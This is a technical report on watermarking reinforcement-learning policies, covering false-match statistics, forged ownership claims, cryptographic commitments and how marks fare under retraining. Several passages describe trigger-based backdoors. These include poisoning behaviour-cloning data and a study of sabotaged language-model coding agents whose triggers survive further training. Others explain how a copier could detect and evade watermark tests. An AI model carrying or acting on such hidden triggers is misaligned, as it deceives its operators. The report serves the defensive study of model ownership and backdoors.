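Each episode ends after 500 steps, so a policy that would drop the pole at step 501 gets the same score as one that would never drop it. The 2019 test ran for 100 episodes, or 50,000 steps. Suppose the marked policy fails once in every 100,000 steps on average, and the unmarked one once in every ten million. The marked policy would fail a hundred times as often, yet it would have about a 60% chance of a perfect score in all 100 episodes.

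The test is even easier because every episode begins with the cart near the centre and the pole almost upright, and a good policy keeps them there. The test therefore shows little about how the policy acts when the pole leans 10 degrees or the cart is close to the edge. These are the ordinary states nearest to the secret ones, so a learned habit of pushing away from the lean would be most likely to do damage there.

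Behzadan and Hsu also marked a policy for only one task, with only one algorithm. The A2C and PPO2 policies in their results were unmarked, so they provide no evidence about how marking would affect policies trained with those algorithms. The results support only the claim that a marked DQN can still balance a pole for 500 steps from an easy start, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that watermarking does not affect the agent's ability to do its main task.

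### What later measurements add

In later results, marking generally seems to reduce performance only slightly, but these results often have limitations. Chen and colleagues stopped training once a marked policy reached a target score, so their averages are, unsurprisingly, just above the target (197.6 against a target of 195, for example). Success rates for the robot policies that Sun and colleagues marked fell from 99.6% to 96.8% on one group of tasks and rose from 89.8% to 93.4% on another.

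Ordinary performance seems to depend on the amount of trigger training. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) examines policies that learn by imitating recorded behaviour. Adding a trigger to about 2% of the recorded data gave an attacker almost complete control over the policy's response. Ordinary performance stayed close to normal until the share of altered data passed a threshold. A watermark owner would want to find that threshold, and in the 2019 scheme would do so by varying how often the agent visits the loop.

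Some of the damage may also be repairable. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of sabotaged coding agents built on language models, training the agents to respond to a trigger lowered their scores on ordinary tasks. A short period of reinforcement learning then recovered most or all of the loss, and the trigger still worked. An owner could likewise try extra ordinary training after adding the mark, but a small DQN may not respond like a large language model.

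### What a better test would measure

The easiest improvement would be to remove the 500-step limit and count how long each policy lasts. Games with open-ended scores would also avoid a cap, and would show whether the result holds beyond CartPole. For each task, researchers should train several marked and unmarked policies from different random starting weights. They should compare the policies after equal total training and again after equal training on the ordinary task. The first comparison would include the effect of spending training time on the loop, and the second would isolate how much learning the loop interferes with the ordinary task.

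Rathbun and colleagues define the harm to ordinary performance as the average gap in value between the two policies over all ordinary states. This covers far more situations than CartPole's usual starting positions, but it would not be enough on its own, because the average can be small even if the marked policy does terribly in a few states. Discounting also means that late failures barely lower the value. At a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that drops the pole after 1,000 steps has a value only 0.004 lower, out of 100, than one that balances it for ever.

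Liu, Wang and colleagues use a stricter measure. At regular points in training, they recorded how far an agent's performance had fallen below its best so far, then averaged the worst tenth of those drops. Some of their agents had normal-looking learning curves, but individual runs were unstable. A marked policy could likewise look fine when its owner saves it, even if the same training often produces policies that perform badly.

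Researchers should also test the ordinary states closest to the secret ones, by starting episodes with the pole leaning or the cart near the edge. Even an excellent policy can't recover from some of these positions, so the marked policy should be compared with unmarked ones. Researchers could then move the inputs gradually from these states towards a secret one, to find where the marked policy switches from catching the pole to pushing away from it. If the switch happens before the pole reaches 12 degrees, the mark is interfering with states in which the policy still has to balance the pole.

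## How strongly does a match show that a policy was copied?

A perfect score on the 2019 loop is weak evidence of copying. If unrelated policies gave arbitrary answers to the secret states, about one in 16 would get a perfect score by chance. A longer sequence makes a chance match less likely, but it doesn't stop people from forging claims, because anyone who can query a policy can invent a sequence of any length that the policy answers perfectly.

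### What the 2019 test measures

Behzadan and Hsu consider a suspect policy highly likely to be an exact copy if it follows the loop in several consecutive episodes. A retrained copy may make mistakes, so they suggest judging partial matches by the average reward over consecutive episodes. They don't set a threshold or calculate how often an unrelated policy would pass, so the probabilities below don't come from their paper.

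Average reward is a poor measure of a partial match, because an episode ends at the first mistake. A copy that gets only state 1 wrong scores −1 when it starts there, the same as a policy that gets all four states wrong. The owner would learn more by testing each secret state separately and counting the right answers.

### The chance of an accidental match

A policy that picks one of the two actions at random at every step has an average score of 0, and its chance of completing all 500 steps is $2^{-500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. This number greatly overstates the evidence for copying when the policy is deterministic, because such a policy takes the same action every time it sees the same state. Only the four distinct states count. There are 16 ways to assign one of two actions to each of them, and one of those ways completes all 500 steps.

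With $m$ actions and $n$ distinct states, the chance of a perfect match is

$$p = m^{-n}$$

To reduce this probability to one in a million, the owner needs 20 states if the policy has two actions to choose from, 10 if it has four, or five if it has 18, the most in any Atari game.

A test that demands a perfect match would miss copies that retraining has slightly changed. If the owner accepts $k$ or more right answers out of $n$, the chance of an accidental match becomes

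$$P(M \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{j} \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-j}$$

With two actions, 33 states and up to three mistakes allowed, the probability of a match by chance is about 0.7 in a million. So the owner can tolerate roughly 10% errors by adding 13 states to the original 20.

*ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022), which describes a watermark for image classifiers, measures the strength of a match in bits, as $-\log_2 p$, so each extra bit halves the probability of matching that well by chance. The 2019 loop provides 4 bits. One classifier in *ROSE* reproduced 33 of 40 secret labels, with ten possible labels each time, which gave about 86 bits. An imperfect match on many questions can therefore be far stronger evidence than a perfect match on a few.

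Testing more suspects also produces more false matches. An owner who tested 1,000 unrelated policies on the four-state loop would expect about 62. If 1% of the tested policies were copies and every copy matched, only about 14% of the matching policies would be copies. With 20 states, nearly all of them would be.

### Unmarked policies don't flip coins

All these figures assume that an unrelated policy is equally likely to choose any action, independently for each state. In CartPole, accidental matches may be rarer than this assumption implies, because the secret answers reverse the usual response to a leaning pole.

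The published results don't fit that expectation very well. All three unmarked policies scored above 0, the average for random play. If the scores count steps instead of rewards, random play would average 2, and two of the three policies still beat that. They evidently gave some of the secret answers without being trained to.

A network can also give the same answer to almost all inputs that are unlike its training data. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fed 10 million random inputs to an image classifier with ten classes. The classifier put 99.6% of them in one class and never used five of the others. A CartPole network that pushed right in every unfamiliar state would fail the 2019 loop, whose answers alternate between left and right, but would pass any test whose expected answers were all "push right".

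A different weakness of the 2019 loop is that one simple rule, pushing away from the pole's lean, produces all four answers. Suppose a policy's action at very large angles depends only on which way the pole leans. Unless it pushes the same way for both leans, it either pushes away from the lean and passes every question, or pushes towards it and fails every question. The four states then amount to one question, so the true chance of an accidental match could be well above or well below 1 in 16.

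Owners can avoid this problem by choosing the secret answers at random. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, do this for classifiers that compare each input with a stored pattern for each class. The owner uses a secret key to generate strange inputs and choose a random label for each. An unrelated model has a one-in-$C$ chance of matching each label, where $C$ is the number of classes. This holds even if the model is biased towards some labels, because the randomness comes from the key.

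They checked their formula for false matches with 36,000 control trials on each of four datasets, using unmarked models and models marked with other keys. On a dataset of handwritten digits, their looser test required 11 matches out of 50. The formula predicted false matches in 0.935% of trials, and they observed 0.925%. The same reasoning would apply to a policy, with actions in place of labels, but it doesn't cover the 2019 loop because the loop's answers follow a fixed pattern.

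Random answers may be harder to teach, since the network that Lounici and colleagues trained on them got only 82% right. But if each answer was an independent, even choice between two actions, an unrelated policy would get at least 82 of 100 right only about three times in 100 billion. That is about 35 bits, compared with 4 for the perfect score in 2019.

The chance of a false match is easy to miscalculate by treating the wrong thing as random. Choi and colleagues take their secret labels from the owner's digital signature, and calculate that requiring 14 right answers out of 100 keeps this chance below one in ten million. This assumes that the signature uses all ten labels equally often, in which case a classifier that almost always gives one label would get about ten right, with very little variation. But in a random string of 100 digits, a given digit appears at least 14 times in about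 one case in eight, so some owners would match such a classifier by luck. A threshold of 14 is therefore much too low unless someone checks that the labels are balanced.

### What three unmarked policies can prove

Testing unmarked policies gives a direct estimate of the false accusation rate, but the 2019 experiment tested only three. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, explain why zero observed errors doesn't mean a rate of zero. With no false matches in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

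$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 3$, this is about 63%. If 63% of innocent policies matched, three innocent policies picked at random would still have a 5% chance of all failing to match. The true rate may be much lower, but three policies are too few to rule out 63%.

Researchers would need 299 unmarked policies with no false match to bring the bound below 1%. That is feasible for CartPole, where training takes little compute, but not for large robot policies. The sample would also have to resemble the policies that owners might accuse of being copies, with different training algorithms, network sizes and random starting weights, because 300 runs of one program would be weak evidence about policies that other people trained.

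When the false match rate is estimated from unmarked models, the number of models matters as well as the number of responses. Sun, Chen and colleagues, who watermark language models, tested 100 responses from each of three unmarked models. None contained the mark, so they put the upper bound on the chance that a single unmarked response contains it at 2.95%. They then required 22 marked responses out of 100, to keep the chance of wrongly accusing a model below one in 1,000. But if a fourth unmarked model produced the mark much more often, the 300 responses from the other three would not reveal it. Random secret answers are a better basis for the estimate, because their false match rate follows from how the owner chose them. Control policies are then needed only to check that the procedure works as intended.

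### How to forge a claim

The formula $m^{-n}$ applies only if the owner fixed the secret sequence without looking at the suspect's answers. A dishonest claimant can look at the answers first and then choose a sequence that matches them.

Suppose someone wants to claim a CartPole policy they had no part in making. They choose four impossible states and query the policy once in each. It outputs left, left, right, left. They then write a watermark environment in which pushing left in state 1 leads to state 2, pushing left in state 2 leads to state 3, and so on around the loop, while every other action ends the episode. The policy scores 500 on this watermark.

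A longer sequence does not prevent forgery. With 1,000 states, the forger needs 1,000 queries, and the resulting match would appear to have odds of one in $2^{1000}$. A thief can do the same with a stolen policy that already carries the real owner's mark, and both the thief and the owner would then present a secret loop and a perfect score.

A match doesn't show that the key existed before the model did. Kallas and Furon point out that this problem is well known from older kinds of watermarking. Even a forger who can't construct a matching key can try random keys until one matches. This takes about $1/p$ attempts if each key has probability $p$ of matching, or about 16 attempts for the 2019 loop.

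### Fixing the secret in advance

The basic remedy is a cryptographic commitment. The owner puts the secret states and answers in a file, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and runs the file through a hash function to produce a short string. In practice, nobody can find a different file that gives the same string. The owner publishes the string somewhere that records the date. In a later dispute, the owner reveals the file, and anyone can hash it to confirm that it gives the published string.

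Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, build this into a general procedure for a judge. The commitment covers the claimant's identity, the claimant's own model, and the secret inputs and answers. The judge then makes four checks:

1. The claimant's own model gives enough of the secret answers.
2. The suspect model does too.
3. The revealed material matches the commitment.
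4. The commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect made one.

This defeats the forger who starts by querying a finished policy, as long as that policy has an earlier date on record. However, most published schemes don't require a date. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp. The owner should make the commitment before releasing the policy, because otherwise a thief could register it first.

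A registration date alone doesn't make a match convincing when the sequence is as short as the 2019 loop. A forger could prepare 16 small policies, one for each possible set of actions in the same four states, and register a commitment to each. One of the 16 will match any future deterministic policy, and the forger can reveal that one and hide the rest. A judge would therefore need to know how many commitments each claimant has made.

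A match is also stronger evidence if claimants can't choose their own answers. Kallas and Furon compare two ways of deriving the answers from a hash, one much easier to forge than the other. In the weaker version, a hash of each state (combined with the owner's key) determines the answer to that state. A forger can alter the last decimal place of a state until its hash gives the answer that the policy already gives. With 20 secret states and two actions, this takes about two tries per state, or 40 in total.

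In the stronger version, a single hash of all 20 states determines all 20 answers. Changing any state reshuffles every answer, so the forger has to get them all right at once, which takes about a million tries. A computer can do that quickly, so 20 states won't stop a determined forger, although they make an accidental match unlikely. With 80 states, the forger needs about $10^{24}$ tries.

Choi and colleagues also generate the secret inputs from a key. They hash the key to get the first input, then hash each input to get the next. The owner reveals the inputs in reverse order, starting with the last one generated. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the owner can reveal some inputs for one test and keep the others secret for later tests. This would be useful for a policy, because a thief who learns the secret states can program the machine to respond to them differently. To use this method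 in the 2019 scheme, the owner would have to convert the hashes into states that lie outside the ordinary task.

### Secrets that fit every policy

A forger may also try to register a sequence that fits policies nobody has trained yet. This is easy in CartPole. The forger picks 20 states in which the pole is toppling, some to the left and some to the right, and registers a push towards the lean as the secret answer for each. Any competent policy will give all 20 answers. Even if the forger committed to the sequence years before the policy was trained, the formula would put the odds of a chance match at one in a million, because it treats the answers as coin flips.

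Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed that the same attack works on image classifiers. They made small changes to images so that several of their own models gave the same wrong label, and found that models they had never seen often gave it too. On one standard dataset, their 100 forged triggers matched an independent model with a different design and different training images 94.3% of the time. The forged triggers also matched Amazon's commercial face analysis service, Rekognition, 68.4% of the time, although the researchers did not know how Amazon had built or trained it. The strictest threshold they considered for the trigger scheme of Adi and colleagues was 59%, so a judge would have wrongly found that Amazon's model was a copy.

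Fingerprints have a similar weakness. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked tests that compare two models' outputs on chosen images. The attack altered the images so that any good model would classify them correctly and with high confidence. In one test, this reduced the measured distance between two independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent models appeared more similar than a model and its copy did on average.

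Taking the answers from one joint hash makes this kind of forgery much harder for policies, because a forger can't just declare that the obvious answers are the secret ones. The judge can also test for forgery by training several independent policies and running the claimed trigger on them. If they match as well, the trigger doesn't identify copies, and the judge should reject the claim.

Independent models can also help the judge set a threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe three options: the highest match rate among independent models, the lowest among known copies, or an average of the two groups. For Adi's scheme on the dataset mentioned above, these came to 10%, 48% and 29%. The first option favours the claimant and the second the suspect, so the judge has to choose before hearing any claim and apply the same threshold to everyone.

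None of these checks is sufficient without the others. If commitments are undated, a forger can make a claim look genuine by tailoring the trigger to one suspect so that it fails on the judge's own models. A forger could also bring repeated disputes to learn how those models behave, so the judge would have to limit disputes or charge for them. The judge could instead choose the trigger and give it to the owner, but then every owner would have to involve the judge before each release, although most will never have a dispute.

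### Showing who did the training

A commitment shows who registered a secret first, but not who trained the policy. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to prove both in *PoLO* by leaving a series of marks in the weights during training.

A verifier gives the owner a secret random number. The owner then trains the model in stages and saves the weights after each one. A hash of the saved weights, the stage number, the verifier's number and the owner's identity determines the mark for the next stage, which the owner continues until that mark is readable in the weights. To check a stage, the verifier recomputes the mark from the earlier weights and looks for it in the later ones. A forger who alters one stage has to redo every stage after it.

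In Deng and colleagues' experiments, forging this record took between 1.1 and 4 times as much computation as honest training. The lower figure is a small margin, and it would not deter anyone from forging the record for a CartPole policy, because honest training takes so little computation. They consider an attack a failure if it takes at least as much computation as honest training, since a rational thief would then train a new model instead. They also assume a policed marketplace in which nobody can sell a model without a valid mark, and they exclude grey markets and internal theft.

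The method would be difficult to apply to a suspect robot, because the verifier needs the saved weights. It has been tried only on image and text classifiers. For a policy, it may be most useful as supporting evidence. The owner could use the training record to show that they made the original, and a trigger to show that the suspect policy came from it.

### What a court would need besides a match

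A court would also have to decide whether the law protects a policy's weights at all. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes a Chinese case about a different kind of model, one that turns pictures into comic-style images. On 31 March 2025, the appeal court upheld a judgment for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, against the company behind the photo app B612. The court protected the model under unfair competition law, but not under copyright law.

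The court held that a model's structure and parameters are "competitive interests", according to China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). China Daily reports that the protection covers advantages gained through training and refinement, which others may not copy or use without permission. A policy is also a set of trained parameters, so its owner could make a similar argument in China, though courts elsewhere may see it differently.

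In such a case, a watermark match would only help show that the defendant's policy came from the claimant's. The claimant would still have to show an interest that the law protects, and that the defendant had no permission. A licensed copy passes the trigger test as well as a stolen one. Kallas and Furon suggest separate triggers for each customer, which would at least show which customer's copy it was.

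The court would also need to be sure that the policy under test is the one in the defendant's product, and that nobody changed the secret sequence after seeing the policy's answers. A neutral verifier who holds the dated commitment and runs the test could provide evidence on both points. Shao and colleagues favour such a verifier, but note that the law has no mature provisions for one yet.

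## Can the secret states be ones the agent normally meets?

The secret states can be ordinary ones if the owner picks states in which the choice of action hardly matters. Chen and colleagues published such a method in 2021, and it identified 95% to 100% of unmodified copies in tests on two simple tasks. A thief is less likely to notice a test made of ordinary states, though the 2021 test was conspicuous in other ways. The drawback is that the mark changes how the agent acts in states it may meet in normal use.

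### How a thief could notice the 2019 test

Chen and colleagues object that the 2019 scheme tests a policy in an artificial environment, which whoever runs the copy can easily recognise and respond to by falsifying the policy's answers. In CartPole, they could add one line of code that pushes at random whenever the cart's position is beyond ±4.8. This wouldn't harm the copy's normal performance, because a working CartPole agent never has to act at those positions. Chen and colleagues also say that owners would often find it hard to provide the extra environment.

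Harder tasks may not have such obvious limits to check, but a statistical detector can do the same job. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a DQN trained for LunarLander, a standard exercise in which the agent lands a small spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs, then altered other runs partway through. When the states jumped abruptly to an unfamiliar range, the best detector scored 0.997 and raised the alarm at once. (The score is the chance that an altered step gets a higher abnormality rating than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guesswork.)

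In another test, Mittag and colleagues replaced each state with one from a few steps earlier. Each state was still ordinary on its own, and the best detector scored only 0.697. On average, its alarm came 323 steps after the change, out of a possible 334, so in most runs it probably never went off. They did not test watermark queries, but their results support the objection, since abnormal states are much easier to filter out than ordinary states that arrive at the wrong time.

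### States in which any action will do

Chen and colleagues call an ordinary state damage-free if it meets two conditions. Let $P$ be the list of the policy's action probabilities in that state, and $a^*$ the most probable action.

1. The variance of $P$ is below a limit $\varepsilon$, so the policy has no strong preference.
2. If the agent takes any action other than $a^*$, it can still finish the episode with a score of at least $\psi$.

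In CartPole, if the policy pushes left with probability $p$, the variance is $(p - 0.5)^2$. It ranges from 0 when both actions are equally likely to 0.25 when one is certain. The 2021 experiment used a limit of 0.15, so the preferred action could have a probability of up to about 0.89, or 0.77 if the researchers used the sample formula for variance, which divides by one less. Under either formula, the limit allows states where the policy clearly prefers one action.

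The second condition is necessary because a policy's probabilities are a poor guide to how safe its other actions are. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)*, face the same problem in language-model systems where one agent assigns subtasks to others. Training raises the best candidate's score regardless of how good the rest are. They therefore add a separate module that rates every candidate, and hide the mark in choices between candidates with about equal ratings. If a step offers no such choice, they skip it and carry the pending part of the mark to the next step. Chen and colleagues instead check each alternative action by playing out the episode.

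### Searching for a sequence

The search starts from a finished, unmarked policy:

1. Put the environment into a randomly chosen ordinary state.
2. Record the policy's action probabilities there. For each action other than the preferred one, play an episode to the end and note the score.
3. If the variance and the lowest score both pass, add the state to the sequence. Otherwise discard the whole sequence and go back to step 1.
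4. Let the policy act, move to the next state, and repeat from step 2 until the sequence is long enough.

This is a brute-force method. LunarLander has three alternative actions in every state, so a sequence of six states would take at least 18 trial episodes, plus all the failed attempts.

The check also changes only one action at a time, but several changes in a row can do damage that no single change would. Chen and colleagues found this problem in CartPole, where they could never complete a sequence if they reversed every action. They instead reversed the action only in every second state, so a six-state sequence contains about three altered actions.

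Another problem with the search as written is that it follows the unmarked policy's actions, while the marked policy will later take different ones and so reach states that the search has not checked. The description of the CartPole experiment suggests that the search there followed the altered actions, which would avoid this problem.

### Training the altered responses

For each damage-free state, the owner randomly picks an action $\hat a$ other than the preferred one and pays a bonus $\eta$ for taking it:

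$$r_e(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \eta & \text{if } s \text{ is in the sequence and } a = \hat a \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The CartPole bonus was 10, so one altered response earned as much as 11 steps of balancing. Chen and colleagues recommend a bonus of 5 to 20 times the ordinary reward. They also started every tenth CartPole training episode from a seed that led to the chosen states, because the agent might otherwise rarely see them.

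Unlike the 2019 scheme, the 2021 method does not separate secret states from ordinary ones. Its bonus raises the value of any ordinary state that leads to a marked one, and an agent could in principle learn to seek bonuses instead of doing its task. Tekgul and Asokan criticise the method for changing the training process and the reward function.

A CartPole agent has little chance to seek out the bonuses, because it almost never returns to exactly the same state, which is four numbers. It seems more likely that the altered response would spread to similar states, since a network tends to respond alike to similar inputs. The search checks only the states in the sequence, and the 2021 experiments did not measure how far the change spreads.

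Finally, the owner runs the marked policy from the first state of each sequence and records the states it passes through and its action probabilities in each. This record is the watermark. It describes what the policy did, so the formula for accidental matches with randomly chosen answers doesn't apply, and the false accusation rate has to be measured in experiments. Anyone with query access could make a similar record of somebody else's policy, so the owner still needs a dated commitment.

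### Comparing action probabilities

To test a suspect policy, the owner puts it into the recorded states and estimates its action probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far they are from the recorded ones. If $\hat p_a$ is the recorded probability of action $a$ and $p'_a$ the suspect's, the divergence in one state is

$$d = \sum_a \hat p_a \ln \frac{\hat p_a}{p'_a}$$

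It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the marked policy pushes left 80% of the time in some state, while an unrelated policy pushes left 40% of the time. Then

$$d = 0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.555 - 0.220 = 0.335$$

The owner adds up the divergences along the sequence, averages the totals if there are several sequences, and calls the suspect a copy if the result is at most 0.5. Two states like the one above are enough to put the unrelated policy over the threshold. A slightly retrained copy that pushes left 75% of the time has a divergence of only 0.007 per state, or 0.04 over six states. The threshold is fairly lenient, because a suspect that pushed left 62% of the time in all six states would have a total of 0.45 and still be called a copy.

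A tester with query access sees only actions, so Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 actions in each state to estimate the action probabilities. If a suspect failed to reach the next state in the sequence, they stopped the test and counted the suspect as unmarked.

### What the 2021 experiments found

They tested stochastic policies on CartPole and deterministic ones on LunarLander. The CartPole policies were trained with REINFORCE, which raises the probability of actions that led to high returns, and had a six-state watermark. The LunarLander policies were deep Q-networks (DQNs).

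For each task, they compared 20 marked policies with a larger group of unmarked ones. The 120 unmarked CartPole policies were the 20 from before marking, 20 new REINFORCE policies, 40 trained with PPO and 40 with A2C. The unmarked LunarLander group had 80 DQNs. The researchers added the mark either while training a new policy or by fine-tuning a finished one.

| Result | CartPole, new policy | CartPole, finished policy | LunarLander, new policy | LunarLander, finished policy |
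|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked policies detected | 96.7% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Unmarked policies falsely accused | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Average task score | 197.6 | 196.2 | 201.6 | 200.8 |
| Pass mark for the task | 195 | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| Detected after further fine-tuning | 95% | 83% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Detected after 16-bit compression | 91.5% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 95.8% |

(The CartPole pass mark is 195 because it belongs to an older version of the task, which stops after 200 steps.)

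The comparison groups are far larger than the three unmarked policies of 2019, but the false accusation rates are too high for the test to settle a dispute alone. The CartPole rates correspond to 5 and 7 false accusations among 120 policies, and the 95% upper bound for the higher rate is nearly 11%. The rate could also be higher for policies that resemble the owner's. If all seven errors were among the 40 REINFORCE policies, their rate would be 17.5%, but the paper doesn't report which policies were falsely accused. As with the 2019 loop, most matches would be false if few suspects were copies. Chen and colleagues suggest using more sequences, which should help if errors on different sequences are largely independent.

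Training stopped once a policy reached the passing score, so the task scores don't show how much the watermark reduces performance. Mittag and colleagues trained a DQN for LunarLander that averaged about 230, so a watermarked policy could pass with a score of 200 and still be well below what is achievable. The 2021 training curves do show watermarked policies learning slightly more slowly than unwatermarked ones.

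The attempts to remove the mark were mild. Fine-tuning lasted 50 episodes in CartPole, because more hurt the policy, and 100 in LunarLander, about a tenth of normal training. Compression only rounded the weights from 32 bits to 16, which typically changes each one by at most 0.05%. Chen and colleagues did not test imitation, arguing that it takes too much data and computing power. However, *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, which has the same lead researcher, had already used it to copy policies.

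Some of the percentages are also hard to explain. If each of the 20 marked policies were tested once, every detection rate would be a multiple of 5%, but 8 of the 12 are not. Repeated tests could account for some of these. For example, 58 successes in 60 tests, three per policy, would give 96.7%. But no number of successes out of 60 or 120 gives 91.5%. The 1.6% false accusation rate doesn't fit 80 policies either, since one error would be 1.25% and two would be 2.5%. The paper doesn't explain these figures, and neither does Chen's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor in Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints them.

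The test also missed some unmodified CartPole copies, which is odd because their true divergence is zero. Chen and colleagues blame errors in estimating the probabilities, but with 10,000 sampled actions per state, these errors would normally add only about 0.0003 to the total divergence over six states. Sampling could still cause a failure if the policy hardly ever takes one of the actions. An action with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 samples. The formula then divides by zero, and the divergence is infinite. Sampling could also cause a failure if two actions are almost equally likely, because the sample may reverse their order and the test would then move on to the wrong state.

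### With a DQN, the test is exact matching

A DQN always takes its highest-scoring action, so that action has a probability of 1 and the others 0. If the suspect takes the recorded action, the divergence is $\ln(1/1) = 0$. If it takes another, the formula again divides by zero. One mismatch therefore makes the total infinite, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as a threshold of 5 or 500. The suspect has to match the whole sequence, and one query per state is enough to check this. If retraining has changed a copy's action in even one of the states, the test misses it.

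The variance condition can't help choose between states for a DQN either. In each state, a DQN gives one of the four actions a probability of 1 and the others 0, so the variance is always 0.1875 and any limit accepts all states or none. The CartPole limit of 0.15 would reject them all. The paper gives no separate limit for LunarLander, and presumably only the trial episodes were used to select states.

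An owner could fix the matching problem by counting right answers, or by using a measure that can't become infinite. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) describes a watermark called AgentWM, which makes language-model agents favour some ways of using their tools over equivalent ones. Its test uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. For a deterministic policy, each wrong answer would add $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), so the owner could set a threshold that tolerates one or two.

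### The tester has to control the agent's state

To collect 10,000 actions in one state, the tester has to show the policy that state 10,000 times. This is easy in a simulator, or through an interface that accepts any input, but nobody can return a real cart to exactly the same position, speed and angle thousands of times.

The repetition also makes the test detectable, even though each state looks normal. The exact state of a moving cart almost never repeats, so a thief could compare each input with the previous one and answer at random if they were identical. The tester could use far fewer queries and spread them over many runs. With 100 actions per state, sampling error would typically add only about 0.03 to the total for a true copy.

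A deterministic policy is much easier to test discreetly. The tester puts the agent into the first state. A copy then goes through the rest of the sequence on its own, at least in a simulator with deterministic physics. To the thief, this looks like the start of a normal episode.

### Which kind of state is better?

Ordinary states can carry a mark only where the task leaves the agent some choice of action, which rules out any state in which the pole is toppling. A task that requires precise control at nearly every step might have no usable sequence. Training can also reduce the number of states that pass the variance test, because a stochastic policy often becomes more deterministic as it improves.

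The states that are safe to mark are also fairly safe for a thief to tamper with. A thief who has the weights can find the states where the policy has no strong preference and choose actions at random there. If the marked policy pushes left 80% of the time in three altered states, replacing that with a coin flip gives a divergence of 0.19 per state, or 0.58 in total, which is enough to fail the test. Chen and colleagues did not try this attack. It would probably reduce the stolen policy's performance somewhat, because the thief doesn't know which states carry the mark and would have to randomise many of them, sometimes several in a row. Filtering out the abnormal states that Behzadan and Hsu use would not reduce performance.

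The choice therefore depends on who controls the test. If a court orders the defendant to hand over the policy file, a neutral expert can query the network directly, without any filter the thief has added. Abnormal states are then better, because they keep the watermark from interfering with the agent's normal task. If the owner can reach the policy only through the thief's service, ordinary states are more likely to return the policy's unaltered output.

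*Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* avoids part of this trade-off by leaving the action probabilities unchanged in every state. A policy that pushes left 70% of the time normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pushes left if it is below 0.7. The method instead generates these numbers from a secret key and shifts each one by an amount that depends on the owner's message. The actions still look like a 70–30 split to anyone without the key, but an observer who has it can work out which message the policy carries from a long enough series of states. The method needs a policy that acts at random, which rules out an ordinary DQN. The mark is in the program that draws the actions, not in the network, so a thief who takes only the weights does not copy the mark.

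## Does the mark survive when a copy is retrained or imitated?

A mark on secret states can probably survive some retraining, but a new policy trained to imitate the marked one doesn't acquire it. Behzadan and Hsu require a watermark to resist removal, but they didn't test any altered copies. The evidence comes from later work, much of it on other kinds of mark.

### What retraining does to answers it never practises

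If someone copies the marked CartPole policy and keeps training it on CartPole, the secret states never come up, so no update directly trains the network to change its actions in them. But every update changes weights that the network also uses for the secret states, so those actions can drift.

Let $g$ be the gap between the scores of the right and wrong actions in a secret state. If retraining moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the new gap is approximately

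$$g_{\text{new}} \approx g + \nabla g \cdot \Delta\theta$$

A secret answer changes only if the gap falls below zero. In a fully trained marked policy the gap should be about 101, far larger than in a typical CartPole state, so it can shrink a lot before the answer changes.

On the other hand, small weight changes from retraining may have a larger effect in the secret states than in normal play. If the 2019 researchers entered the pole's angle as 25, without converting it to radians, a change of 0.01 in one first-layer weight shifts a hidden unit's input by 0.25 in a secret state. At the angles where a CartPole episode continues, the same change shifts it by at most 0.002. Retraining could then change the policy's actions in the secret states while hardly affecting how well it balances the pole. If they did convert the angle, the shift in a secret state is only about 0.004, and this problem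 mostly disappears.

Retraining on CartPole could also strengthen the policy's tendency to push towards the lean at larger angles too, and all four secret answers might then reverse together.

This drift can be severe. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, gave a simulated robot arm a task with four stages. The policy could already do the last two, but it had to learn the first two before it could reach them again. After 100,000 steps of further training, its success rate on the final stage fell to zero, although it still gave some of the correct actions a high probability. After 500,000 steps, it gave the correct actions a low probability throughout that stage, and larger networks also showed forgetting.

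The early collapse is another reason for an owner to test each secret state separately, because a copy can fail the whole loop while still responding correctly in some of those states.

Wołczyk and colleagues largely prevented the forgetting by continuing to train on recorded examples of the old behaviour during the new training. The arm then completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. A thief has no reason to do this for the secret answers, and wouldn't know which examples to use. The arm could also relearn its old skills once it reached the later stages again. A stolen CartPole policy has no such chance, because it never encounters the secret states in normal use.

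The closest test of a watermark on policies of CartPole's size is by Chen and colleagues, who still detected 83% to 97% of their marked policies after brief fine-tuning. However, they placed their marks in ordinary states, which the agent can revisit during retraining.

### GuardVLA, a mark for robot models

The most detailed results on retraining come from much larger models. Sun and colleagues developed GuardVLA for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A vision network extracts features from the images, and a component called the projector converts them into a form a language model can process. An action head then turns the language model's output into seven numbers that control the arm's movement, rotation and gripper.

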